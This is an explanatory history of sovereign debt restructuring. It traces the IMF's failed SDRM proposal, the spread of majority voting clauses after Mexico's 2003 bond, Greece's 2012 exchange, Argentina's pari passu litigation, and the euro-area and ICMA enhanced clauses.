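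By this stage the SDRM resembled one very large majority clause more than a bankruptcy court. To staff its dispute forum, the Managing Director would choose seven to eleven judges or practitioners, who would select a pool of 12 to 16 candidates. Four members of the pool would serve in any one crisis. They could register claims, oversee votes and settle disputes, but could not rule on whether a country's debt was sustainable or compel anyone to produce evidence. Creditors holding 40% of the claims could end the procedure.

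### An amendment that the United States could block

Even this version needed the force of law in every country where a creditor might sue. Krueger thought it unwise to rely on a few national laws, because creditors could write future contracts that let them sue somewhere else. Legislatures might also wait for one another to act first. A treaty could take effect in all member countries at once.

The IMF already had a treaty, its Articles of Agreement. According to the Managing Director's report, an amendment needs acceptance by three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the total votes. The amendment then binds every member, including those that rejected it. A country could escape the SDRM only by leaving the IMF, which Krueger thought very unlikely given the benefits of membership.

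In 2002 the IMF had 183 members, so at least 110 would have had to accept the amendment. Votes depend mainly on the size of each country's financial contribution, and the United States held about 17% of them, so the other 182 members together fell short of the required 85%. Under this rule, unlike under an ordinary treaty, a small country could not have stayed outside and offered its courts to holdouts. But the rule also gave the United States a veto. Congress had a veto too, because American law requires its authorisation before the government can accept an amendment to the Articles.

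On 8 April 2003 the Managing Director reported that most executive directors broadly supported the design, but that the SDRM lacked "the requisite support" among the members for an amendment. Four days later the committee of ministers decided that it was "not feasible now" to establish the mechanism, according to the IMF communiqué reproduced in Hansard (2003), the British parliamentary record. The ministers looked forward to majority clauses becoming standard practice and wanted work to continue on some of the issues the proposal had raised, such as fairness between creditors. In a statement published by the US Treasury (2003), O'Neill's successor, John Snow, more bluntly called further work on the SDRM "neither necessary nor feasible".

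### Why the proposal failed

American opposition was enough to defeat the amendment, but it does not explain why the Treasury rejected a proposal so close to what its own secretary had requested, or why other governments did not fight harder for it. *Sovereign Debt Restructuring*, a paper written around March 2003 for the Group of 24 developing countries, noted that no group of countries had endorsed the proposal.

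Private creditors had the clearest motive to oppose the proposal, and Blustein described Taylor's speech as a victory for them. They had no votes at the IMF, so they needed a government to act on their behalf, and they had made their hostility known before Taylor spoke. This suggests, but does not prove, that lobbying decided the matter. Taylor also had a practical argument that contracts could change without years of treaty negotiations. The IMF's concessions evidently did not satisfy investors. Snow still cited market reactions in April 2003, after the IMF had given up any power to approve a stay.

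Borrowers' opposition is more surprising, because the SDRM was supposed to help them. Crean's *Sovereign Debt Restructuring Mechanisms* (2012) describes considerable criticism from emerging-market governments as well as financial institutions, and Snow cited both groups. Accounts of the episode often mention Mexico and Brazil, but neither Snow's statement nor the Managing Director's report names a country.

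Borrowing governments had reasons to object. In her first speech, Krueger said that the mechanism might reduce capital flows to emerging markets, and that this "would be no bad thing" if lenders were judging risk better. A finance minister who had to keep selling bonds would probably have disagreed. A government that expected to need a rescue might also prefer a large IMF loan to a procedure meant to make such loans less necessary.

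Krueger replied that default was already so painful that making restructuring somewhat easier would not tempt governments to default or undermine lenders' confidence. Most studies of majority clauses had found no consistent increase in interest rates, but the SDRM would have been a much bigger change. No country ever borrowed with the mechanism in force, so nobody knows how it would have affected interest rates.

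Distrust of the IMF also contributed to the plan's defeat. The pamphlet acknowledged that people might not see the IMF as impartial, and the later changes did not remove its conflict of interest. The IMF would still decide how much to lend and what economic policies to require, and those decisions largely determine how much money is left for private creditors. Its own loans, meanwhile, would be exempt from any reduction. Critics of the financial system did not support the plan either. Raghavan reported in *Krueger plan on sovereign debt avoids the issue* that debt experts thought it would not solve the problem.

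*Revisiting sovereign bankruptcy* (2013) attributes the repeated rejection of sovereign bankruptcy procedures partly to countries' reluctance to give up powers. Truman similarly wrote in 2002 that the world was not ready to hand these judgments to a supranational body. Debtor countries would have given up little under the IMF's proposal, since only they could start the procedure and they could withdraw at any time. The countries whose courts normally hear these cases, above all the United States and the United Kingdom, had more to lose, because the dispute forum would have had exclusive jurisdiction during a restructuring. Concern about sovereignty therefore explains resistance in Washington better than it explains resistance among borrowers.

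The American veto was probably decisive, but the borrowers' reluctance made it easy to use. If a large group of debtor countries had demanded the SDRM, the Treasury would have had to oppose the governments the plan was meant to help. Instead, it could cite their objections. It could also point to an alternative, because in February 2003 Mexico had sold a New York bond with a majority clause, perhaps partly to head off the SDRM.

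### The case that the idea was sound

The SDRM's defenders can fairly say that it lost because it lacked votes, and that nobody ever tested it. *Sovereign Bankruptcy (2014)*, a law article, argued that an international bankruptcy court was still the best solution, and the United Nations took up the idea of a treaty again that year. Peru's case supports the defenders, because the SDRM would have counted Elliott's old bank debt in the vote, and a large enough majority could have bound Elliott.

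But Peru was only one case, and Krueger admitted that the wider evidence was thin. She said that fears of lawsuits disrupting restructurings in Pakistan, Ukraine and Ecuador had proved too pessimistic. She added in her pamphlet that creditors had so far sued governments relatively rarely, and that there was too little evidence to conclude that the threat of lawsuits would always prevent a deal. A government that regarded holdout creditors as an occasional nuisance had little reason to amend a treaty to deal with them.

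Krueger's argument about delay also contained a tension. She expected the SDRM to encourage countries to restructure before they had spent their reserves. Yet to reassure lenders, she argued that governments would remain very reluctant to default because they feared economic disruption, political upheaval and the loss of access to credit. If those fears are the main reason governments wait, a better voting procedure will not make them act much sooner. It could still shorten negotiations and prevent a few creditors from undoing a deal that most have accepted.

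## How majority voting clauses spread after Mexico's bond of February 2003

On 26 February 2003 Mexico sold $1 billion of twelve-year bonds under New York law that let holders of 75% of the principal change the payment terms for everyone. Five smaller countries had sold similar bonds since 1997, and almost nobody had noticed. But Mexico was one of the largest emerging-market borrowers, and it registered its bonds for public sale in the United States, so newspapers and finance ministries paid attention. According to Gelpern and Gulati, bonds with majority clauses grew from 40% to 60% of the outstanding stock over the next three years. American officials credited market forces, although they had spent months urging governments to make the change.

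### What Mexico changed and what it conceded

Mexico took the 75% threshold from English-law bonds but counted the votes differently. The IMF's *Collective Action Clauses* (2003) explains that under English law the majority is usually 75% of the votes cast at a meeting. Holders of 75% of the principal must normally attend, but if too few come, a second meeting needs only 25%. On a $1 billion bond, holders of $187.5 million could then bind everyone else. American institutional investors disliked this, so Mexico required 75% of all the outstanding principal, or $750 million. The drawback is that a holder who ignores the vote in effect votes no, which matters most when many small investors own the bond.

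Mexico also barred its public bodies from voting any bonds they owned. This partly addressed investors' long-standing worry that a government would sway the vote through bondholders under its influence, but the rule didn't cover private banks that a government might pressure.

Another concession made it harder to repeat Ecuador's exit consents. Mexico raised the vote needed to change most non-payment terms from 50% to two thirds, and to 75% for a few important ones, such as its waiver of immunity from lawsuits.

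Mexico had several competing drafts to choose from. In June 2002 the Group of Ten set up a working group under Randal Quarles, John Taylor's deputy at the US Treasury. Lawyers from England, Germany, Japan and New York wrote model clauses for the group. The Emerging Markets Creditors Association (EMCA), which represented investors, had already circulated a draft. In January 2003 EMCA and six other financial trade associations backed a compromise version.

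| | Who can change the payment terms | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| EMCA draft, May 2002 | Holders of 95% of the principal | Stronger rights to enforce the debt |
| Group of Ten, September 2002 | Holders of 75% of the principal, or 75% of the votes at a meeting | A bondholder representative, a trustee to control lawsuits, financial disclosure |
| Joint industry draft, January 2003 | Holders of 85%, unless holders of more than 10% object | Detailed disclosure, creditor committees at the debtor's expense |
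| Mexico, February 2003 | Holders of 75% | None of these |
| Brazil, April 2003 | Holders of 85% | None of these |
| Uruguay, April 2003 | Holders of 75% of a series, or of two thirds of each series and 85% of all the affected series together | A trustee, disclosure before a vote, limits on exit consents |

To block a deal on a $1 billion issue, a fund would need to buy a little over $100 million of the bonds under the joint industry draft, but a little over $250 million under Mexico's clause. Mexico left out nearly everything else the Group of Ten had recommended. Mexican officials argued that nobody could sensibly fix the procedure for a restructuring that might happen many years later.

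### How fast others followed

Brazil and Uruguay adopted majority clauses in April 2003, which made it harder for investors to dismiss Mexico as a special case because of its strong credit. Brazil had been out of the international bond market for about a year and had just elected a left-wing government, yet it received more than $7 billion of orders for a $1 billion bond. Uruguay was close to default and put the clauses into the new bonds it offered in exchange for its old ones. South Africa, South Korea, Belize and Guatemala followed within months, according to the IMF's *Progress Report to the International Monetary and Financial Committee on Crisis Resolution* (2003).

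The 2004 edition of the same report, the IMF's *Progress Report to the International Monetary and Financial Committee on Crisis Resolution*, allows a quarterly comparison for emerging markets.

| | Jan–Mar 2003 | Apr–Jun 2003 | Jul–Sep 2003 | Oct–Dec 2003 | 1 Jan–23 Mar 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York-law bonds with majority clauses | 1 ($1.0bn) | 22 ($12.8bn) | 5 ($3.6bn) | 4 ($4.0bn) | 14 ($10.6bn) |
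| New York- and German-law bonds without them | 14 ($8.1bn) | 4 ($2.5bn) | 7 ($3.5bn) | 7 ($4.2bn) | 2 ($1.5bn) |

The change was a little slower than Gelpern and Gulati suggest when they write that "the floodgates opened" after the first three countries moved. The second-quarter figures include the bonds from Uruguay's exchange. In the second half of 2003, bonds with and without the new clause were about equal in value. Some of those without it were German-law bonds, whose issuers worried that German consumer law might invalidate the clause. By early 2004 the new clause clearly dominated.

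Countries also converged on Mexico's threshold of 75%. Belize, Brazil, Guatemala and Venezuela began with 85%. Turkey and Peru, whose credit ratings were below investment grade, used 75% in September and November 2003. Brazil announced in April 2004 that it would do the same.

The IMF's *Progress Report on Crisis Resolution* (2005) puts the share of bonds with majority clauses at about 31% at the end of 2002 and 53% in June 2005. The 2002 figure is lower than Gelpern and Gulati's 40%, probably because it covers only emerging markets. The share rose both through new borrowing and because several countries in distress exchanged old bonds without the clauses for new ones that had them. Argentina issued $35.2 billion of new bonds in its 2005 exchange, and those under foreign law contained majority clauses.

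### Who persuaded Mexico

In September 2002, five months before its bond sale, Mexico still seemed firmly opposed to collective action clauses (CACs). Its finance minister, Francisco Gil Díaz, reportedly told a meeting of officials and investors, "we are never doing CACs!" In November he wrote US Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill a thirteen-page letter rejecting both the clauses and the Sovereign Debt Restructuring Mechanism (SDRM).

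To find out what changed, Gelpern and Gulati tried to reach everyone directly involved in the shift, about 200 people. They collected more than 100 accounts from officials, investors, bankers, lawyers and economists, promising confidentiality and letting people tell the story in their own terms instead of answering a questionnaire. They sought several accounts of each event, showed drafts to many interviewees, and compared what they heard with nine published explanations.

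Lawyers get the credit in several of those explanations. In an earlier study, Gulati and Stephen Choi gave much of it to Cleary Gottlieb, which advised both Mexico and Uruguay. But people involved in Mexico's deal consistently said the lawyers had not pushed for the clauses. Mexican officials took the firm's early memos to mean the clauses would add little, and the finance ministry made the decision itself. Lee Buchheit, the Cleary Gottlieb partner whom the press called the father of the clauses, apparently played a small part in Mexico's bond and a much larger one in Uruguay's.

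The Group of Ten's model clauses did not have the effect that some scholars had expected either. In theory, borrowers could take an official model as a sign that others were about to switch, but no borrower or investor said that it had reassured them in this way. The clauses did give Mexico a respectable source for the 75% threshold. They also added to the number of rival drafts, and Mexican officials disliked having every term of their contracts reopened.

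The case that large investors led the shift is weaker still. *The Wall Street Journal* credited Mohamed El-Erian of the fund manager Pimco with promising in advance to buy Mexico's bonds. Many interviewees said that he had offered to help arrange a shift to the clauses, but just as many said that he was unhappy that Mexico had not consulted him and that he did not buy the bonds. EMCA was furious and called the 75% threshold "a joke" in an email the day after the sale. The trade associations had accepted some form of majority clause by then, but Mexico rejected most of the protections they wanted in return.

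The US Treasury pressed for majority voting clauses. From late 2002 it tracked upcoming bond sales and called finance ministers, debt managers, bankers and lawyers. Borrowers and bankers blamed each other, and both blamed investors. The Treasury noted in its log that one bank "will not raise CACs [collective action clauses] with issuers". Since nobody wanted to go first, the Treasury and some investors sensibly tried to arrange a joint announcement by several highly rated countries, potentially including Mexico, South Korea, Poland and South Africa. Mexico cancelled at the last minute because it was preparing its own bond.

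Treasury officials insisted that they had made no threats and promised no rewards, and Gelpern and Gulati found nothing to contradict them. Borrowers and investors denied that anyone had pressured them but were sure that others were being pressured. For some countries a threat would have been unnecessary. Brazil was the IMF's largest debtor, and Uruguay was seeking official loans while it restructured. One official from a rich country thought it obvious that Uruguay would use the clauses when it asked for money. Mexico did not need official loans, so pressure alone is a poor explanation for its decision.

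Mexican officials gave a different reason, saying they were tired of official initiatives and investor campaigns that might end in terms they could not control. "We didn't like the fact of being pushed around," one of them explained. Bankers and lawyers had also heard that a small country was about to accept the industry's draft, which could have set a bad precedent for everyone else. Nobody could name the country, so this may have been a rumour. By moving first, Mexico could choose the terms itself and look like a leader.

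### The threat of a treaty

Most interviewees linked the clauses to the SDRM, and only three said the change might have happened without it. Eichengreen, Kletzer and Mody also judged in *Crisis Resolution* (2003) that the Institute of International Finance, the main association of international banks, would not have accepted majority clauses without the IMF's initiative.

The SDRM had this effect even though the American veto left it very little chance of adoption. Many of its opponents told Gelpern and Gulati that they had always expected it to fail eventually. Mexico's officials feared the debate more than the treaty. They worried that as long as governments discussed bankruptcy for states, investors would keep thinking about default, and countries that had no plans to default might have to pay more to borrow. At an IMF conference in January 2003, Mexico's spokesman said that finance officials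 should build hospitals, not morgues. Adopting the clauses was a way to end the debate.

The threat also hindered a deal. Industry representatives offered more than once to accept majority clauses if officials dropped the SDRM. The September 2002 meeting broke down because the United States would not agree. O'Neill wanted the two plans to compete and had told his deputies not to undermine the IMF's. He left office in December, and in January the White House economist Glenn Hubbard publicly favoured contracts. Mexico sold its bond a month later, when the treaty was already losing support. If Mexico had acted mainly out of fear that the treaty would pass, it would have had more reason to do so in the autumn.

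This makes the episode an awkward model for anyone who hopes to get voluntary agreement by threatening a law. Nobody had planned the SDRM as a bluff. The IMF believed O'Neill meant what he said, and his deputies promoted the clauses partly to prevent the SDRM. The threat probably helped make the clauses acceptable, but only after the people who could withdraw it were ready to.

Other things had changed since the failed appeals of the 1990s. Argentina had defaulted on about $100 billion of bonds, and the Treasury was campaigning much harder. Interest rates in rich countries were very low, so investors were eager for emerging-market debt. Mexico had already raised the money it needed for the year, so it could risk a failed sale. Interviews cannot separate the treaty's effect from the effects of these other changes.

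The interviews have further limits. People spoke two years or more after some of the events, when they knew that the clauses had succeeded, and several claimed credit for them. Gelpern and Gulati acknowledge the risk of faded memories and hindsight. Confidentiality probably made people franker, but it prevents outsiders from checking what they said. The figure of only three dissenters is a count of opinions about what would have happened in different circumstances, from members of a small community who may have repeated the same story to one another. However, the interviews led Gulati to give up his own earlier explanation, which suggests that he and Gelpern were not just looking for confirmation.

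Their evidence about the clauses' importance is stronger, because it concerns what people thought of their own decisions. No emerging-market official gave the clauses' potential to change the course of a crisis as a reason for adopting them. Most participants thought the clauses were probably useful but minor. One fund manager said investors do not read such provisions and are supposed to sell before a crisis comes. Borrowers and officials mainly wanted to send a message. Mexico wanted to show leadership, and the US Treasury wanted to show it was serious about ending bailouts.

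The market drove the change only in the narrow sense that no law required the clauses and each country decided for itself. The demand came from governments, the banks refused to promote the clauses, and many of the investors who spoke up opposed them. Even after the first bonds sold well, US Treasury staff kept making calls for months. South Africa issued a bond in London under New York law as a favour to the United States. Gelpern and Gulati conclude that American officials behaved less like regulators than like a party to the contracts.

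### What the clauses cost borrowers

Mexico's bond gave the first evidence on whether investors would charge more for majority clauses. IMF staff compared it with the country's other bonds and found no evidence of a higher yield, though some calculations showed a premium of up to 0.1 percentage points. The most critical analyst put the premium at less than 0.25 points. On $1 billion of debt, premiums of 0.1 and 0.25 points would add $1 million and $2.5 million a year in interest.

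Mexico's bond was an imperfect test of whether the clause raised borrowing costs. Mexican officials and their bankers chose a maturity that made the bond hard to compare directly with the country's most heavily traded bonds, so that nobody could blame the clause if borrowing cost more. The sale also took three days of telephone calls instead of the usual six hours. Still, the results for Brazil, South Korea, Turkey and Peru looked similar. The IMF cautioned that plentiful money was helping all emerging-market bonds at the time.

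Economists had been studying whether the clauses raised borrowing costs since the late 1990s by comparing English-law with New York-law bonds. Eichengreen and Mody examined about 2,000 international bonds and found that the clauses lowered costs for strong borrowers and, if anything, raised them for weak ones. In a 2001 IMF working paper, Torbjörn Becker, Anthony Richards and Yunyong Thaicharoen looked at prices both at the time of sale and in later trading, and found no increase in costs for either group.

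Theory allows both results. Investors do not expect a strong borrower to abuse the clause by pushing through a worse offer or defaulting when it could pay, so they may value the flexibility. With a weak borrower, the fear of abuse may cancel or outweigh the benefit.

Comparing bonds under the two laws was also difficult. Early in 2003, Latin American governments had issued 169 of the 270 New York-law bonds in the IMF's count but only 47 of the 158 English-law bonds, while emerging European countries had issued 77 of the English-law bonds. The comparison was therefore partly between two regions with different investors and histories of default. Weak borrowers' yields also move a great deal for reasons unrelated to their contracts, so small differences in method can change the estimated effect of a clause.

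Studies of English-law bonds were a weak guide for Mexico for another reason. Countries that borrowed in London used the clause routinely, so investors did not read it as a sign of a country's plans, as they might a sudden change in New York. Investors who already held billions of dollars of English-law bonds told officials that they would charge more for the same clause in New York. When governments had moved between the two kinds of bond, the prices of their existing bonds showed no effect, but the market had hardly noticed those changes. On 31 January 2003, after a year of public argument, the clauses still made no statistically significant difference to yields across a large sample of bonds. This was better evidence, though these bonds had also been sold before the argument began.

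Later rules made a fairer test possible. From 2013, euro-area governments had to put majority clauses into new bonds with maturities of more than a year, so investors could no longer infer anything about a borrower from its use of one. Carletti, Colla, Gulati and Ongena, in *The Price of Law*, found that these bonds traded at lower yields than similar bonds without the clauses. But most were under domestic law, which a parliament could rewrite, so investors may have valued the clause as protection against that. Chung and Papaioannou (2020) studied international bonds under foreign law and found that the enhanced clauses introduced in 2014, which can count votes across several series, were associated with lower borrowing costs for both strong and weak borrowers.

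On balance, majority voting clauses raised borrowing costs little or not at all, though fear of higher costs had kept countries from adopting them in New York bonds. The evidence is weakest for the case that worried these countries most, a financially weak country adopting the clause alone in a bad year, because no such country went first.

### A small market with a visible leader

The change could happen quickly because so few people had to agree to it that the Treasury could realistically telephone them all. In 2003 the main index of emerging-market government debt covered 33 countries, and four of them, Mexico, Brazil, Russia and Turkey, made up more than half its value. About half a dozen investment banks managed most of the bond sales. Half a dozen American law firms wrote nearly all the New York-law contracts, and a few dozen funds held most of the debt.

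Concentration among banks and law firms does not guarantee change, since the same firms had kept using the unanimity rule throughout the 1990s. They worked for the borrowers and saw no reason to raise a subject that their clients disliked. Kahan and Klausner's work on boilerplate had suggested that banks and lawyers with many clients would lead a change in standard terms. In this case Mexico, a large borrower, led the change, and the banks and lawyers spread it by treating Mexico's contract as the new model. Within months, traders had stopped asking whether a bond contained the clause.

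It also mattered which country led. Kazakhstan's clause had no effect on the market, and emerging-market governments did not see themselves in the same position as Canada or the United Kingdom. Mexico was similar enough to other emerging markets to serve as an example and strong enough to take the risk. Brazil and Uruguay then showed that weaker countries could adopt the clauses too.

Because Mexico's clause became the standard, other countries also adopted its limits. Mexico's officials and lawyers had wanted a clause that investors would accept quickly and that changed as little as possible, and they did not expect to use it. Uruguay, which was restructuring its debt, wanted a stronger one. After its exchange, the participants calculated how majority clauses in the old bonds would have affected participation. Clauses that worked one series at a time would have raised it by only a few percentage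 points, while counting votes across series would have added up to ten. Yet by April 2004 no other country had copied Uruguay's cross-series vote. Argentina and the Dominican Republic adopted versions of it in 2005, when they too were exchanging debt they could not pay on the original terms. Most countries that were only selling new bonds kept Mexico's clause, with its separate vote for each series.

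## Greece, Argentina and voting across all bonds at once, 2010–2016

In February 2012 Greece asked private investors to exchange almost €206 billion of bonds for new ones worth far less. It was the largest sovereign restructuring on record. It exposed the weakness of majority clauses that apply to one bond series at a time, because investors with enough votes in a single series could keep that series out of the deal. Two years later, holders of old Argentine bonds with no majority clause stopped the country from paying the creditors who had accepted its offers. Officials and lawyers responded to these cases with a clause that counts votes across all of a country's bonds.

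### Greece's vote under its own law

Greek law governed €177.3 billion of the bonds, more than 86% of the total, according to *The Greek Debt Restructuring* (Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati, 2013). These bonds had no majority clause, so changing their terms required every holder's consent. About €20 billion more fell under English law and had majority clauses that applied to each series separately.

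Greece's parliament could have cut the payments on the Greek-law bonds directly, but investors might have challenged that as expropriation under the Greek constitution, the European Convention on Human Rights or international law. On 23 February 2012 parliament instead passed an act that gave the bondholders a vote. Holders of at least half the principal had to take part, and two thirds of the principal voting had to approve. Votes were counted across all the Greek-law government bonds together, so the result in any one series did not matter. If every holder voted, opponents would have needed more than €59 billion of bonds to block the deal, far more than any fund could buy.

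Greece gave investors only two weeks to decide, because a bond of €14.4 billion fell due on 20 March. For each €100 of old bonds, it offered €15 in short-term notes from the European rescue fund, which were almost as good as cash, and €31.50 in new Greek bonds under English law. It added a growth-linked security that had almost no market value. At market prices the package was worth about €23. Holders of 82.5% of the Greek-law bonds accepted, and the act bound the rest.

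Other factors besides the voting rule contributed to this result. Banks and other regulated institutions held as much as 60% of the debt, and governments and regulators could press them to accept, as they had pressed banks in the 1980s. The cash-like notes also appealed to investors who doubted that Greece would honour its new bonds. But at least 40% of the debt belonged to other investors, and without the act each of them could have refused. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint against the act by Greek citizens who had lost money in the exchange.

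### The foreign-law bonds that escaped

The act could not change the foreign-law bonds. Investors kept €6.4 billion of debt out of the exchange, most of it under foreign law. This debt was spread across 25 bonds, 24 of them under foreign law. Bondholders voted down the new terms in 16 of the foreign-law bonds, too few voted in another, and Greece did not attempt a change in the other seven. By value, 71% of the foreign-law debt eventually joined the exchange. When Chamon and colleagues report that holders of more than half of the foreign-law bonds refused, they are therefore probably counting bond issues rather than euros.

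The first of these bonds to mature was an English-law issue with €435 million outstanding. Dart Management, a fund that had also held out against Brazil and Argentina, reportedly owned almost all of it. English-law clauses usually required between two thirds and 75% of the votes, so a fund could block the change with about €109 million to €145 million of this issue, even if every holder voted. On 15 May 2012, nine days after an election that failed to produce a government, Greece paid in full.

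By July 2013 seven of the bonds had matured, and Greece had paid the holdouts in full each time. Investors who accepted the offer got securities worth about €23 for every €100 of old bonds. If the holdouts had accepted the same terms, their claims would have shrunk by about €3.4 billion, which is small compared with the €107 billion the exchange cut from the face value of Greece's debt. Greece could afford to pay them, but Zettelmeyer and colleagues expected the precedent to make future restructurings in Europe harder.

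### A treaty that requires a contract clause

In February 2012, before Greece held its vote, euro-area countries responded to the crisis by signing a treaty to create the European Stability Mechanism, a permanent fund that lends to euro-area governments in trouble. The treaty (ESM 2021, consolidated version) gave the new fund the tasks of two temporary ones. It also requires members to include a standard majority clause in all new government bonds with maturities of more than a year, starting in January 2013.

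This arrangement combines the statutory and contractual approaches by binding governments through the treaty and investors through the bond contract. No government had to go first. The treaty also covers domestic-law bonds, but bonds sold before 2013 kept their old terms.

The standard clause lets a government put one proposal to several bond series. At a meeting, the proposal needs 75% of the votes overall and two thirds of the votes in each series. Lawyers call this a two-limb vote. It is easier to win than a separate 75% vote in each series, but holders of just over a third of one series can still keep that series out of the restructuring.

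In 2019, euro area governments agreed in principle to replace the existing voting rule with a single-limb vote, which counts all bond series together, with no separate vote for each. Grund and Stenström proposed a similar change in *A Sovereign Debt Restructuring Framework for the Euro Area*. They also discussed using a special chamber of the EU's Court of Justice or an arbitration body to settle disputes when contracts fail. The governments adopted only the contract change. They initially planned to use the single-limb clause in bonds sold from January 2022, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Economic and Financial Committee Launches Consultation on Single-Limb Collective Action Clauses* (2019).

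The change is still waiting for a broader reform of the ESM treaty, which every member must ratify. The Economic and Financial Committee, a body of senior finance officials, announced that the clause would apply to new bonds from the first day of the second month after the reform takes effect. On 21 December 2023 Italy's Chamber of Deputies rejected the reform by 184 votes to 72, with 44 abstentions (Eunews, 2023). Every other euro-area country had approved it by then. In May 2026 Bonini's *ESM* reported that Italy's partners had paused their push for ratification until after its 2027 election. Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January 2026, had ratified the reform, so Italy was again the only country blocking it. Italy was still blocking it alone on 9 November 2026, when *Mes*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, found no sign that it intended to ratify.

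Italy is a veto player here, not a holdout. Bonini attributes its objection to the stricter terms on which the reformed fund would lend to governments, which have little to do with how bondholders vote. The same reform would let the fund provide about €80 billion to help deal with failing banks. The governments put the new voting clause in this package, which made it depend on a dispute about something else.

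The original treaty was easier to bring into force because it needed ratification only by members responsible for 90% of the fund's capital. Italy, with about 18%, could still have blocked it alone, though a small country could not.

### Argentina and the 7% who refused

The New York-law bonds on which Argentina defaulted in December 2001 required unanimous consent to change their payment terms. Argentina did not complete an exchange until 2005. Holders of 76% of the debt accepted, although Zettelmeyer and colleagues estimate that their average loss was also 76%. Argentina's congress passed a "lock law" that barred the government from reopening the exchange, to convince holdouts that no better offer would follow. Congress suspended the law for a second exchange in 2010, which brought total acceptance to about 93%.

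The new bonds had a two-limb majority clause. Changing several series together required approval from holders of 85% of their combined principal and two thirds of each series, according to Credit Slips (2019), a blog on credit and bankruptcy. A series that fell short of two thirds was excluded from the change, but its yes votes still counted towards the 85%. The clause did not apply to the old bonds, whose holders had never agreed to it.

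The remaining 7% included ordinary savers as well as funds that had bought the bonds at a deep discount. The best-known fund was NML Capital, owned by Elliott, the hedge fund that had sued Peru. NML won judgments in New York but could seize little property. In October 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship, but an international tribunal ordered the ship's release that December. Gelpern wrote in 2013 that Elliott's efforts to collect had largely failed. She described sovereign debt as "mostly unenforceable" but said it "never goes away".

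### The order that stopped payment to everyone else

NML had more success with the argument that Elliott had used against Peru in Brussels. Argentina's old bonds contained a *pari passu* ("with equal step") clause, which promised that the bonds would rank at least equally with the country's other foreign debt. Many lawyers read such clauses as promises about legal rank, which barred a government from passing a law that placed these creditors behind others. NML argued that the clause also barred Argentina from paying the new bonds while paying nothing on the old ones.

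Judge Thomas Griesa of the federal court in New York ruled for NML in December 2011, and an appeals court agreed in October 2012. Both courts relied on Argentina's wider conduct, including the lock law. They did not rule that a government breaches the clause merely by missing a payment on one debt while paying another.

Griesa then ordered that whenever Argentina paid a share of what was due on the new bonds, it must pay NML and the other plaintiffs the same share of what it owed them. Argentina owed only the current interest on the new bonds, but the default had made the plaintiffs' whole claim of about $1.33 billion due at once.

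Suppose $100 million of interest fell due on the new bonds. If Argentina paid all of it, it also had to pay the plaintiffs the full $1.33 billion. If it paid half the interest, it owed them $665 million. It could avoid paying the plaintiffs only by paying no interest on the new bonds.

The order also covered the banks and clearing houses that passed on Argentina's payments. Argentina had ignored American judgments for years, but a bank with a business in New York could not ignore them. NML no longer needed to find Argentine property to seize, because it could block Argentina's payments to other bondholders.

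The US government had supported Argentina on this point, arguing that the ruling would make future restructurings harder. The appeals court replied that nearly all recent New York-law bonds had majority clauses, which it believed effectively ended the problem of holdout lawsuits. That view was too optimistic, as Greece's English-law bonds had shown a few months earlier.

On 16 June 2014 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal. Argentina then sent $539 million to Bank of New York Mellon for holders of the new bonds, but the bank could not pass the money on without violating Griesa's order. Argentina defaulted again when a grace period ended on 30 July, this time on the creditors who had accepted its offers. The order allowed a small group to block the other creditors' payments entirely, whereas one holdout in the example of a hundred creditors cost each of the others about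 $4,000.

Argentina could have afforded $1.33 billion, but it feared that other holdouts would demand the same treatment. It estimated their total claims at about $15 billion. Until the end of 2014, the new bonds also entitled their holders to any better offer that Argentina voluntarily made to the holdouts. That right cannot explain the whole delay, because the dispute continued for more than a year after it expired.

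The deadlock ended after Mauricio Macri, who wanted Argentina to borrow abroad again, became president in December 2015. In February 2016 the government agreed to pay Elliott and three other large funds about $4.65 billion, roughly half of it to Elliott. Congress repealed the lock law, the courts lifted the order, and in April Argentina sold $16.5 billion of new bonds and used $9.3 billion of the proceeds to pay holdouts. That December Griesa's court rejected later claims by other bondholders, ruling that paying some creditors and not others did not by itself breach the clause. The ruling made the precedent narrower than many had feared, but it came more than two years after the second default.

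### The enhanced clause

Work on a stronger clause had begun before that default. The US Treasury brought together investors, borrowers, lawyers and officials to discuss it, and the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body for the bond market, consulted its members. The first draft contained a two-limb vote. In a supplement that June, ICMA (2014) proposed adding a single vote across all the affected series, arguing that this would discourage funds from buying enough of one series to block a deal. When ICMA (2014) published the final clauses on 29 August, its general counsel pointed to the possible global effects of Argentina's default.

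The enhanced collective action clause lets a government choose among three voting procedures. It can hold a separate vote in each bond series, which requires 75% of that series. It can hold a two-limb vote, which requires two thirds of all the principal and more than half of each series. Or it can hold a single vote, which requires 75% of all the principal, regardless of how any one series votes. The single vote also requires uniform applicability (Galli and Guibaud, 2022), which broadly means that the government must offer every bondholder the same new bonds or the same choice of new bonds.

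A second clause dealt with the Argentine ruling. ICMA's *Standard Pari Passu Provision for the Terms and Conditions of Sovereign Notes* (2014) keeps the promise of equal rank but adds that the government has "no obligation to effect equal or rateable payment(s)" on its other foreign debt, so a holder of such a bond could not use NML's argument.

These clauses are mainly for foreign-law bonds, since a government can usually rewrite bonds issued under its own law, as Greece did. Clifford Chance's *New ICMA sovereign collective action and pari passu clauses* (2014) quotes a warning from the Institute of International Finance that such retroactive changes may undermine the integrity of financial markets. A clause that investors accept when they buy the bond avoids this objection.

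### What it costs to block a vote

Suppose a country has ten bond series of $500 million each, $5 billion in total, trading at 30 cents on the dollar. One fund wants to defeat the restructuring, and all the other bondholders support it.

| Voting procedure | Majority needed | Bonds needed to block | Cost at 30 cents | What the fund blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vote in each series | 75% of the series | Just over $125 million of one series | About $37.5 million | The change in that series |
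| Two-limb vote | Two thirds overall and more than half of each series | $250 million of one series | $75 million | The change in that series, and possibly the whole proposal |
| Single vote | 75% overall | Just over $1.25 billion across all series | About $375 million | The whole proposal |

The fund would have to spend about $500 million to buy more than a third of all the bonds and defeat the overall part of the two-limb vote. Blocking one series would cost much less, so that lower cost is the practical barrier to holding out.

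Blocking a single vote across all ten series costs a fund ten times as much as blocking a separate vote in one. With separate votes, a fund that keeps one series out of a deal may be paid in full from the money that the other nine give up. Defeating the single vote stops the relief for all ten, so the government is no better able to pay the fund than before. The fund may get a better offer, but it would have to share the improvement with the other bondholders.

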